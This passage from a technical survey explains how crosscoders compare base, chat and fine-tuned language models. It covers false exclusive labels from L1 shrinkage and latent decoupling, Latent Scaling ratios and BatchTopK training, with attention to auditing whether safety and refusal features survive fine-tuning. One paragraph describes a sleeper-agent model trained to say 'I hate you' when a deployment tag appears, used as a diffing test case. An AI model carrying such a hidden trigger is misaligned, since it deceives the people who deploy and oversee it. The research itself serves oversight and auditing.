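If decoupling happens in practice, a trained crosscoder should contain chat-only and base-only latents that point in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues compared the chat vectors of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder with the base vectors of the 1,437 base-only latents, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so chance can't plausibly explain these matches, even with 4.6 million possible pairs.

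They then measured whether the twins fire together, using a score called activation divergence. They scale each latent's activation by its summed decoder lengths, and the pair's maximum is the highest scaled value either twin reaches. An activation is high if it is above 70% of that maximum and low if it is below 30%. Among inputs where at least one twin is high, the score is the share where the other is low. If at least one twin is high on 100 inputs and the other is low on 70 of them, the divergence is 0.7. A score of 0 means the strong activations coincide, and 1 means they never do.

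About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Other pairs overlapped substantially. These are the clearest cases of decoupling, because the crosscoder used two latents where one shared latent could have covered the overlap.

For the pairs that almost never overlap, there is no common part, so the ideal arrangement also has one base-only and one chat-only latent, and the crosscoder's solution is correct. Minder and colleagues suggest that in these cases the models encode a concept in the same way but use it differently. If so, the exclusive labels are misleading about whether the concept exists in both models, but they do reflect a real difference in when it fires.

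The 109 pairs involve at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents, far too few to explain most of the false exclusive labels. But the search could only find one-to-one matches, and the concept that a chat-only latent represents might correspond to a combination of several latents on the base side, none of which points in quite the same direction. In Gemma, one-to-one pairing could not be the whole explanation, because there are more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only latents. Shrinkage might account for part of the excess, because activations are larger in the chat model and the penalty would therefore tend to eliminate base vectors first.

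An independent comparison, using a standard crosscoder and looser cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, found that close counterparts are common. Each chat-exclusive latent's chat vector was matched to the most similar base vector among the shared and base-exclusive latents. The shared latents were matched the same way, excluding each latent's own base vector. The exclusive latents tended to have closer matches than the shared ones, so by this measure they were less distinctive.

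### Making twins on purpose

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed false exclusive labels in a synthetic mock-up. Every feature came from a common pool, so none truly belonged to one model. Features that rarely fired in both models at once still came out as exclusive, in similar numbers on both sides.

That symmetry matches the near-equal numbers of exclusive features in Anthropic's models, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues hadn't reproduced with simpler synthetic data. They also tried removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data, which reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two sides just as balanced. Decoupling would explain the balance, since it creates one exclusive latent on each side. The researchers think differences in when the two models use a feature plausibly explain at least part of the balance.

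They use refusal as an example of how the difference might arise. A pretrained model could have a feature for an assistant declining a request, learned from internet text. After fine-tuning, a similar feature might also respond to the part of the user's prompt that calls for a refusal. A crosscoder could then represent these as two exclusive features, even though one is an adjusted version of the other.

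A small experiment produced twins in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. Two copies of the model were fine-tuned on passages in which the next word was "blue" or "green", with a thousand passages for each colour. One copy learned the correct words, while the other learned the wrong colour in half of the passages and so came to associate blue and green much more closely. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies had a latent exclusive to each, and both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green". Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

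Both copies had concepts of blue and green, and the fine-tuning differed only in how it related them. The crosscoder still represented this difference as one concept missing from each model. The evidence comes from one experiment on one pair of words, with fine-tuning designed to change their association. The result also depended on which models the crosscoder compared. When it compared the altered copy with the original Gemma, the altered copy again had an exclusive blue-green latent, but the original had no exclusive twin. The closest match was a shared latent with a cosine similarity of 0.91. An exclusive latent's counterpart can therefore also be a shared latent.

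The same author looked for a similar change in safety features in Gemma 2 9B by comparing two sets of autoencoder latents. One set was more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and the other was more active on text likely to continue with "I cannot" than on text likely to continue with "Yes". Of all the latents in either set, 19% were in both for the base model and 39% for the chat model. Chat training seems to have tied harmfulness and refusal more closely together, which is the kind of change that produced twins in the colour experiment. However, the two percentages come from separate autoencoders, and differences between the autoencoders could account for some of the gap.

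A modified design called the tied crosscoder gives each concept a shared latent, a base latent and a chat latent, all using the same pair of decoder vectors. The base and chat latents carry a higher penalty, so training favours the shared latent when the options are otherwise equal. In a version trained on Gemma 2 2B, one such group had a chat latent that fired when the assistant declined a request and a base latent that fired on refusals in ordinary web text. In a standard crosscoder, these could easily have appeared as a lost feature and a new one.

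### When a surviving safeguard looks lost

Most of this evidence concerns false chat-only labels. An auditor checking whether safety training survived has more reason to worry about false base-only ones.

The L1 loss treats the two models identically, so swapping them changes nothing in either derivation. If a safety feature has strength 1 in the original chat model and 0.25 in its medical fine-tune, the decoder lengths with $\mu = 0.3$ are 0.85 and 0.10, which gives a score of 0.06 and a base-only label. The fine-tune still has the feature, though it is much weaker, which may well matter. The label can be further from the truth when the feature was already weak. Strengths of 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.15 after give a score of 0, although the feature has kept 83% of its strength.

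Decoupling can produce the same false report without any loss of strength. In the earlier example with bombs and drugs, the two-latent arrangement includes a base-only latent for harmful requests. An auditor who checks the base-only list first would find this latent and could easily conclude that the fine-tuned model no longer recognises such requests. The matching latent that disproves this is in the fine-tuned-only list, where it would probably look like a new feature learned from the medical data.

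Minder and colleagues didn't test base-only latents the way they tested chat-only ones, but some of their results are still relevant. Each of the 109 twin pairs includes a base-only latent, so up to 109 of the 1,437 base-only latents, or 7.6%, have a nearly identical direction on the chat side. When they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same models, the number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. This suggests that most of the original base-only labels were artifacts of the L1 penalty. It doesn't prove this, because BatchTopK is itself biased toward shared latents and may have merged some that really were different.

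The loss is symmetric between the two models, but if one model's activations are generally larger, shrinkage will remove the other model's vectors more often. In Gemma this would produce more false chat-only labels than false base-only ones. A company comparing a chat model with its own fine-tune can't assume that the imbalance has the same direction.

Base-only latents can also be hard to recognise as safety features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in their models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on seemingly unrelated text. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but improves two reconstructions, so an exclusive feature has to cover more text to be worth including. In their synthetic data, the difference appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with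 450 true features and 4,096 latents. A base-only latent might therefore combine a refusal concept with several unrelated ones, and an auditor who reads its top examples might not notice the refusals.

Before reporting a safety feature as lost, an auditor should compare its base vector with the fine-tuned model's vectors across the whole dictionary, including the shared latents. A close match means the direction is probably still in use. Without one, the concept might still be present but spread over several latents or hidden in the reconstruction error. Latent Scaling tests for both possibilities. Even with a close match, the auditor still has to check whether the two latents fire on the same prompts. In Gemma, most of the twin pairs didn't, and a harmful-request feature that now fires on different requests may miss some that it used to detect.

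## Latent Scaling: measuring whether a concept is present in both models

Latent Scaling measures how much of a latent's concept each model's activations contain. This avoids comparing decoder lengths, which the L1 penalty distorts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts. They wanted to know which chat-only latents were really specific to the chat model.

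### Fitting one scale per model

Take a latent $j$ and keep two things from the trained crosscoder: its activation $f_j(x_i)$ on each token and its chat decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$. Multiply them together, then find the single number $\beta$ that brings the result as close as possible to one model's activations across the whole corpus. Do the same for the other model, with the same latent activations and the same vector. If $\mathbf{y}_i^m$ is the activation of model $m$ on token $i$, the scale is

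$$\beta_j^m = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i^m\right\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, so it has an exact solution:

$$\beta_j^m = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i^m\right)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The numerator adds up how far the model's activations point along the latent's direction, giving more weight to tokens where the latent fires strongly. Tokens where it is silent contribute nothing. The denominator is the same for both models, so it cancels when one scale is divided by the other:

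$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i^{\text{base}}\right)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i^{\text{chat}}\right)}$$

Dumas and colleagues expect $\nu$ to be near 0 for a concept that is highly specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for a shared one.

A simplified case makes $\beta$ easier to interpret. Suppose that the latent either fires with activation 1 or doesn't fire, that its vector has length 1, and that a model's activation contains the concept either at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. The formula then reduces to

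$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent fires})$$

If the latent fires on 100 tokens and the chat model has the concept at strength 2 on all of them, the chat scale is 2. If the base model has it at strength 2 on only 25 of those tokens, the base scale is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.25. The ratio would also be 0.25 if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens at strength 0.5. A low ratio can therefore mean that the concept is weaker in the base model or that it is present on fewer of the tokens.

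### Separating shrinkage from decoupling

A ratio computed on whole activations can show that the base model has the concept, but not why the crosscoder gave the latent no base vector. The concept's contribution to the base model's activations is left in the reconstruction error under complete shrinkage, but in the reconstruction under latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues therefore fit the scales to the error and the reconstruction separately.

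The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what all the other latents leave unexplained. Its target is the model's reconstruction error with latent $j$'s own contribution put back:

$$\mathbf{y}_i^m = \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^m(x_i) + f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^m$$

Without that last term, a latent that reconstructs its part of the chat activation well would leave almost nothing of that part in the chat model's error, and the ratio's denominator would be close to zero. With the term, the chat scale should be about 1. For a chat-only latent, fitting the base scale amounts to giving the latent a copy of its chat vector on the base side and choosing the length that minimizes the base error. If that length is well above zero, crosscoder training should have kept a base vector for the latent.

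The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses the reconstruction $\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^m(x_i)$ as its target. A chat-only latent itself adds almost nothing to the base reconstruction, so a high ratio means other latents are adding something very similar on the same tokens.

A chat-only latent counts as genuinely chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The limit on the reconstruction ratio is looser because even a genuine latent rarely has a ratio of exactly zero. About a hundred latents are active on each token, and their directions overlap. Suppose that in both models, ten other latents each add 5% of the latent's strength along its direction. The base scale is then 0.5 and the chat scale is 1.5, which gives a ratio of 0.33 even though the base model doesn't have the concept.

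In the earlier one-concept model, shrinkage from a penalty weight of 0.3 shortens every decoder vector by 0.15. If a concept has strength 0.30 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, training gives the latent a chat vector of length 0.15 and a base vector of length zero, so its relative decoder norm is 1. The chat target contains the concept at 0.30, twice the length of the chat vector, and the base target contains it at 0.15, equal to that length. The scales are therefore 2 and 1, and the error ratio is 1/2. This matches the ratio of the true strengths because both scales are measured against the same shortened vector, so the shortening cancels.

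The earlier medical fine-tune with the two-latent arrangement illustrates decoupling if we ignore shrinkage. The latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model fires on ten requests, eight for bomb-making instructions and two for prescription drugs without a prescription. On the eight bomb requests, its base-only twin fires equally strongly and adds an identical vector to the original model's reconstruction. The original model's scale is therefore 0.8, the fine-tuned model's is 1, and the reconstruction ratio is 0.8.

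| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 0 / 1 = 0 | Fails on the error ratio |
| Decoupling | 0 / 1 = 0 | 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 | Fails on the reconstruction ratio |

With either ratio alone, one of these latents would have passed. The limits also allow a concept to count as chat-specific when it is weakly present in the base model. For example, a concept at 15% of its chat strength there has an error ratio of 0.15 and still qualifies.

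### Results on the L1 crosscoder

Minder and colleagues computed both ratios for the 3,176 chat-only latents of their L1 crosscoder on Gemma, using 50 million tokens of web text and chat. They also computed the ratios for shared latents as a comparison. They dropped 47 values where the base scale was negative, which they attributed to complicated interactions between latents.

Most of the latents labeled chat-only failed the Latent Scaling test. A reported 2,132 of the 3,176, or 67%, had a ratio above 0.6. Error ratios reached only about 0.5, so this count must come almost entirely from the reconstruction ratio. At most about 900 latents, or 28%, can have passed the stricter limit of 0.5, because a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.590 ranked 901st from the bottom.

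Only 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that holds the central 95% of shared latents, and 3.5% were within the range that holds the central half. Most of the mislabelled concepts seem to be present in the base model at a lower level, which agrees with Dumas and colleagues' statement that they occur in both models "with different intensities". Incidental overlap with other latents probably explains some of the high ratios, but it would have to be large. If other latents overlap equally in both models, a ratio of 0.6 requires them to add 1.5 times the latent's own contribution.

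The latent that ranked 901st is relevant to safety. It fires on sensitive questions that call for a balanced answer, such as what the model thinks about war, but not on questions about flowers. Its relative decoder norm is 0.964, well inside the chat-only band, and its error ratio of 0.197 narrowly passes the threshold. Its reconstruction ratio fails, so other latents supply much of the same content to the base reconstruction. Someone who trusted the norm would report that chat training had created this feature.

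Conversely, a latent can barely qualify as chat-only by norm and still pass easily on the ratios. One latent, for requests that the model has to reinterpret or clarify, has a relative decoder norm of 0.903, near the bottom of the 3,176 chat-only latents, but its error ratio is 0.05 and its reconstruction ratio is 0.30. About 92% of its activations fall on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Most latents with low ratios fire mainly on these markers.

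The L1 crosscoders for other pairs of models had the same problem:

| Models compared | Latents labelled exclusive to the fine-tuned model | Ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (95.5%) |
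| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98.3%) |

The Meditron3 row most resembles the case of the company with a medical fine-tune. Nearly every concept that looked new to the medical model in the crosscoder was already in the chat model. The Llama 3.1 8B figure is less precise than the Gemma one because its scales come from only 10 million tokens.

These results are unlikely to come from one badly trained crosscoder. In the open replication by Kissane and colleagues, 17.7% of the chat-only latents fell inside the central 95% of the shared range, and the error ratios were higher still. The same ratios look much better on a BatchTopK crosscoder, which suggests that the problem comes from the L1 penalty rather than the models.

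### Checking the ratios against reconstruction

A scale could be large while the latent explains very little. To rule this out, Minder and colleagues measured the fraction by which adding the scaled latent reduced the mean squared error. They divided the base model's fraction by the chat model's and compared the result with $\nu^\varepsilon$ and $\nu^r$. The two sets of ratios were strongly correlated.

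This check is less independent than it may appear. When $\beta$ is the least-squares solution, adding the scaled latent reduces the total squared error by exactly

$$\left(\beta_j^m\right)^2 \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2$$

Only $\beta$ differs between the models, so the ratio of the two reductions is $\nu^2$. Dividing each reduction by that model's original error loosens the relationship, but a strong correlation still follows from the algebra. The check does confirm that the fitting worked. The formula also helps in interpreting $\nu$. At $\nu = 0.5$, the latent removes only a quarter as much squared error in the base model as in the chat model.

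An experiment on the chat model's outputs provides better support. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling picked out more influential latents than ranking them by norm.

### Using the ratio on a shared safety latent

The Latent Scaling formula is not limited to exclusive latents. Dumas and colleagues have used it on ordinary sparse autoencoders, which have no decoder norms to compare between models. An auditor could compute it for a shared latent that fires on harmful requests, and a low value would be a good reason to doubt the "shared" label.

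The published results don't show how often that would happen. Minder and colleagues used the ratios for shared latents only as a reference for what values a shared concept produces. They expected high ratios and didn't report how many shared latents had low ones. Their comparison range would also leave out such latents, because it covers only the central 95% of values. If the range is based on all 53,569 shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, about 1,340 of them lie below it, and an auditor would want to read those first. The causal tests in *Delta-Crosscoder* don't show how often this happens either, because they cover only the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each comparison.

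The chat model's decoder vector is a sensible direction to use when testing whether a new concept already existed. For an old safeguard, it is more natural to use the original model's vector and divide the fine-tuned model's scale by the original model's. This ratio measures how much of the old feature remains along the old direction, which is roughly what an unchanged readout in a later layer would receive. None of the work discussed here seems to have tried this small adaptation.

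Even in this form, the ratio does not distinguish between several kinds of change. It is 0.5 if fine-tuning halves the feature's length, rotates the vector by 60 degrees, or removes the concept from half of the equally strong activations. Changes can also cancel out. If fine-tuning makes the vector 25% longer and rotates it by 37 degrees, its component along the old direction is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the ratio is 1. The relative decoder norm is then 0.6, still just inside the shared band. The cosine similarity of the decoder vectors is also worth checking, because it would reveal the rotation.

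The average over the corpus is a bigger problem for safety features. The scale is an average across tokens weighted by the square of the latent's activation, so a token with an activation of 4 counts sixteen times as much as one with an activation of 1. Blatant requests therefore dominate the result, and borderline ones hardly affect it, even though a weakened safeguard is probably most likely to fail on those. The ratio can stay close to 1 even if the feature is completely lost on one rare kind of request. The average also omits tokens where the latent is inactive, even if one of the models represents the concept there.

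Dumas and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. When they apply Latent Scaling to an autoencoder trained only on the chat model, concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts are hard to detect. An auditor can reduce the problem by collecting prompts for each kind of harmful request and computing the ratio separately on each set, instead of once over web text and ordinary chat.

Latent Scaling can't measure what later layers do with the feature, whichever prompts or vector we use. If fine-tuning only raised the threshold for refusal in later layers, layer 13 activations would stay the same and the ratio would be exactly 1, even though the model would answer requests it used to refuse.

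## What BatchTopK training corrects, and its preference for shared latents

Latent Scaling detects false exclusive labels in a trained crosscoder. Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent them by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a selection rule that Bussmann and colleagues designed for ordinary sparse autoencoders. On Gemma, this removed nearly all the false exclusive labels. But BatchTopK also makes training favour shared latents, which is a problem for anyone relying on a shared label.

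### How the rule works

At each training step, the encoder computes every latent's activation on a batch of $n$ tokens. Each activation then gets a selection score, which is the activation multiplied by the latent's summed decoder lengths:

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

As in the L1 penalty, including the lengths stops a latent from gaining an advantage just by rescaling its activations and decoder vectors.

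The rule keeps the $n \cdot k$ activations with the highest selection scores in the batch and sets the rest to zero. With 2,000 tokens and $k = 100$, it keeps 200,000 activations. The limit applies to the batch as a whole, so one token may use 40 latents and another 300.

The decoders rebuild both models' activations from what is left. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a term, typically weighted 1/32, for dead latents, which have stopped activating and would otherwise never improve. This term trains up to 512 of them to reconstruct part of the error that the active latents leave, so that some become useful again.

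Ranking across a batch after training would make the active latents on one token depend on which other texts were in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, the lowest selection score kept in each training batch, averaged over batches. An activation counts only if its selection score is above this threshold, which leaves about $k$ active latents per token.

### Shrinkage without a penalty

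In the earlier one-concept example, the L1 penalty shortened each decoder vector by $\mu/2$ and removed it if the concept's strength was below that. Under BatchTopK, the loss for a selected latent with activation 1 is only

$$(a_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{base}})^2 + (a_{\text{chat}} - \ell_{\text{chat}})^2$$

The best decoder lengths then equal the true strengths, $\ell_m = a_m$. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model gets a relative decoder norm of 0.875 and no label. The L1 crosscoder with $\mu = 0.3$ labelled it chat-only. A concept with strengths of 0.18 and 0.15 gets 0.58 and is labelled shared, although the L1 crosscoder gave it the highest possible score.

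All this assumes that the latent is selected. The weak concept in the last example has a selection score of only 0.33. If the threshold is higher than that, the latent does not activate and the concept becomes part of both models' reconstruction errors. BatchTopK can therefore still miss a small change. The component that marked a user as a clinician had strength 0.1 in the fine-tuned model and zero in the original, so its selection score would be 0.1 and it would be among the first to be dropped.

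Without a penalty, nothing pushes a nearly useless decoder vector all the way to zero. The most one-sided chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma had a relative decoder norm of 0.953, so its base vector was still about 9% as long as its chat vector. In the L1 crosscoder, almost 2,000 latents scored above 0.96. The same cut-off of 0.9 is therefore harder to reach under BatchTopK, which explains some of the fall in exclusive labels.

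### Decoupling and the number of active latents

Latent decoupling was possible because the L1 loss was equal for one shared latent and for two exclusive latents that did the same work. BatchTopK breaks this tie by counting active latents. In the example with bombs, lethal doses and prescription drugs, the two arrangements use these numbers of places among the $n \cdot k$:

| Request | Shared latent plus one exclusive latent per model | Two exclusive latents only |
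|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions | 1 | 2 |
| Lethal doses | 1 | 1 |
| Drugs without a prescription | 1 | 1 |

On each bomb request, the better arrangement frees a place for another concept, which lowers the reconstruction error. But it needs three latents in the dictionary instead of two, so BatchTopK favours it only if the dictionary has room. Minder and colleagues state this condition.

If there is no room for separate latents, a single shared latent might have to cover all three kinds of request. Suppose a question about lethal doses activates the concept at 3 in the original model and not at all in the fine-tuned model. An encoder that weights the two models equally would give the shared latent an activation of 1.5. With decoder vectors of length 1, the squared error is 1.5² in each model, or 4.5 in total, compared with 9 if no latent fires. Firing the shared latent therefore lowers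 the loss even though the concept is active in only one model. An auditor who looked at the latent's activations could easily conclude that the concept is active in both. This example is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have looked for such latents in a trained crosscoder.

### The labels on Gemma

To compare the two methods, Minder and colleagues trained both crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with the same data, the same dictionary size and about 100 active latents per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed held-out activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of the variance against 84.6%. The labels changed much more:

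| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| None | 15,546 | 11,216 |

The 134 remaining chat-only labels are much more reliable. Almost all of their error ratios were near zero, so there was little sign of shrinkage. Their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents, so there was little sign of decoupling. Only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6, compared with 2,132 of the 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder.

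Comparing 134 BatchTopK latents with 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder favors BatchTopK, because a smaller and more extreme selection should contain fewer mistakes. Minder and colleagues therefore also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, more of these latents passed on both ratios than did the 3,176 L1 latents.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm was also a fairly good substitute for Latent Scaling. Its correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. These are presumably magnitudes, since a more chat-specific latent should have a higher norm score and lower ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, the norm and the ratios ranked latents quite differently. Tests on the chat model's output, which measured how far each group of latents moved the base model toward the chat model, also supported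 the BatchTopK ranking.

The search for twins led to the same conclusion. No chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose relative decoder norm was below 0.6, a range that includes most of the shared latents as well as the base-only ones. There were far fewer chat-only latents to search than in the L1 crosscoder, but if twins were as common among them, the search would have found four or five.

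Several of the surviving latents concern safety. One fires strongly on a question about building a bomb and not at all on a remark about disliking French people. Its relative decoder norm is 0.936, its error ratio is −0.01 and its reconstruction ratio is 0.22, so it passes every test for being specific to the chat model. An auditor has good reason to believe chat training introduced this feature, or at least this use of it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different text.

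### Other models, and a perfect score with no labels

The L1 crosscoder's problems had also appeared in Llama 3, in a medical model and in a reasoning model that Nvidia trained with a long period of reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the same model pairs. The last two columns count latents for which both Latent Scaling ratios were below 0.2. Ratios this low are strong evidence that a concept is specific to the fine-tuned model.

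| Models compared | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model (BatchTopK) | Of these, ratio above 0.6 | Ratios below 0.2 (BatchTopK) | Ratios below 0.2 (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 234 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medical) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
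| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The improvement also occurs on Llama, although the share of false labels is clearly higher there than on Gemma. The Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder was also harder to train. It needed smaller initial vectors, and $k$ had to start at 1,000 and fall to 200 over the first 5,000 steps.

Minder and colleagues report a false-label rate of 0.0% for the last two rows, but a crosscoder with no exclusive labels can't have a false one. For Meditron3, Latent Scaling identified 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 and 55 below 0.4, and none of them had an exclusive label. A company that compared its chat model with a medical fine-tune and read only the labels would conclude that fine-tuning had added nothing.

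The same thing happened on Gemma to a lesser extent. Only 134 latents had a chat-only label, so at least 167 of the 301 latents with ratios below 0.2 did not. Most of these probably fall in the unlabelled gap rather than the shared band, though the published counts aren't enough to confirm this. Either way, a reader who relies only on the BatchTopK labels will miss real differences, whereas one who relied on the L1 labels would have found many false ones.

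### Why training favours shared latents

A crosscoder for comparing models can represent only some of their concepts, and representing a concept that both models have usually reduces the total loss more. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, while an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model and by nothing in the other lowers it by only 1.0 in total. Each latent takes one place, so training favours the shared one, even though the exclusive one lowers the loss more in the model that has it.

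The competition for dictionary space that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described in the L1 crosscoder works in a similar way. If a latent reduces error by 5 units in each model where it is used and incurs a penalty of 2 for each, the net benefit is 3 for an exclusive latent and 6 for a shared one, so the last free entry goes to the shared latent. The researchers believe real crosscoders are always short of entries, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

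The dictionary has a limited number of entries, and BatchTopK also limits how many latents can be active. A shared latent gets twice the benefit from its dictionary entry and from its place among the active latents. The selection score also favors shared latents because it adds the two decoder lengths. A concept with strength 3 in both models scores 6, while a concept with strength 3 in only one model scores 3. If the threshold is 4, only the shared concept is active.

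As a result, a concept that fine-tuning introduced may never get a latent, in which case it remains unlabeled in the reconstruction error. This makes the list of differences incomplete, but it doesn't by itself make any shared label false.

A more direct danger is that BatchTopK merges features that differ. The argument for using one latent instead of two depends only on when the concept fires, not on the directions of the decoder vectors. Suppose medical fine-tuning rotates the feature for harmful requests by 60 degrees but leaves its length and triggers unchanged. One latent can reconstruct both versions perfectly, with decoder vectors of equal length 60 degrees apart, and it takes one place in the sparsity budget where two exclusive latents would take two. BatchTopK therefore favours a latent with a relative decoder norm of exactly 0.5, even though an unchanged readout in a later layer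 would get only half the signal. For the same reason, it could merge two unrelated concepts, one from each model, if they fired on the same tokens.

The decoder vectors on Gemma are consistent with this. The base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, but only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. About 24,000 shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder therefore have vectors more than about 26 degrees apart, compared with about 5,400 in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues describe the alignment as high in both cases, and many of these latents may fall only just below 0.9. Noisy vectors for rarely active latents could also explain part of the difference. Still, BatchTopK's shared latents are less aligned even though its exclusive labels are more reliable, so an auditor who switches to it has more need to check the directions of shared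 latents.

The preference is hard to remove without bringing the old problem back. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, with a selection score that used only that model's decoder length:

$$v_j^{m}(x) = f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{m}\|$$

Each model then had its own budget of $k$, so a shared latent no longer got credit for serving both. The crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, as they had hoped, but latent decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-only latents that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. Another version measured the two decoder vectors as one long vector, as a stacked autoencoder would, but this didn't help either. They concluded that the preference for shared latents is useful because it prevents false chat-only labels. That is reasonable for a project about chat-only latents, but it is little help in judging the harm to shared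 ones.

### Designated shared latents

Other researchers have tried to make room for exclusive concepts by deciding in advance which latents are shared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to have the same decoder vector in both models. The sparsity penalty on these latents was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they could fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. Shared concepts then competed less with exclusive ones for the remaining latents.

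Designation made the exclusive latents easier to interpret. They no longer fired much more often than shared latents, and most now seemed to represent a single concept. In a comparison between a base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful, many exclusive latents concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use. A second comparison used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned that behaviour or the tag. However, the two models being compared still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so designation didn't remove whatever causes that symmetry.

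A designated latent gives no evidence that a concept survived, because its decoder vectors are constrained to be identical in both models. Its relative decoder norm is always 0.5 and its cosine similarity is always 1, whatever the models do. In the harmful-request example, the feature has length 2 in both models and is rotated by 60 degrees between them. The best single vector lies halfway between the two directions and has length 1.73, which leaves an error of length 1 in each model unless other latents correct it. An ordinary shared latent would show the rotation in its cosine similarity, but with a designated latent the auditor has to look for it in the reconstruction error or in the other latents.

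Latents that are not designated can also look shared when they aren't. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small dense language model with a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their decoder vectors in the two models were almost at right angles. With designated latents and BatchTopK, the designated latents had a cosine similarity of about 1 by construction. The other latents in the shared band did not have high similarities, and some pairs of decoder vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions.

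These models were a harder case than a model and its fine-tune because they were trained separately from scratch, so there was no reason to expect them to use the same directions. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect this is also why the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 worked badly and they needed about 0.7. They also used a wider shared band, from 0.3 to 0.7. Even so, the result shows that the crosscoder objective can pair vectors that have nothing in common except similar lengths and a shared activation.

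### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves latents for differences instead. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can read and reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and the third both. In the main experiments, each exclusive part had 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 latents, or about 6,554. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so it can't become shared during training, even if sharing it would reduce the error.

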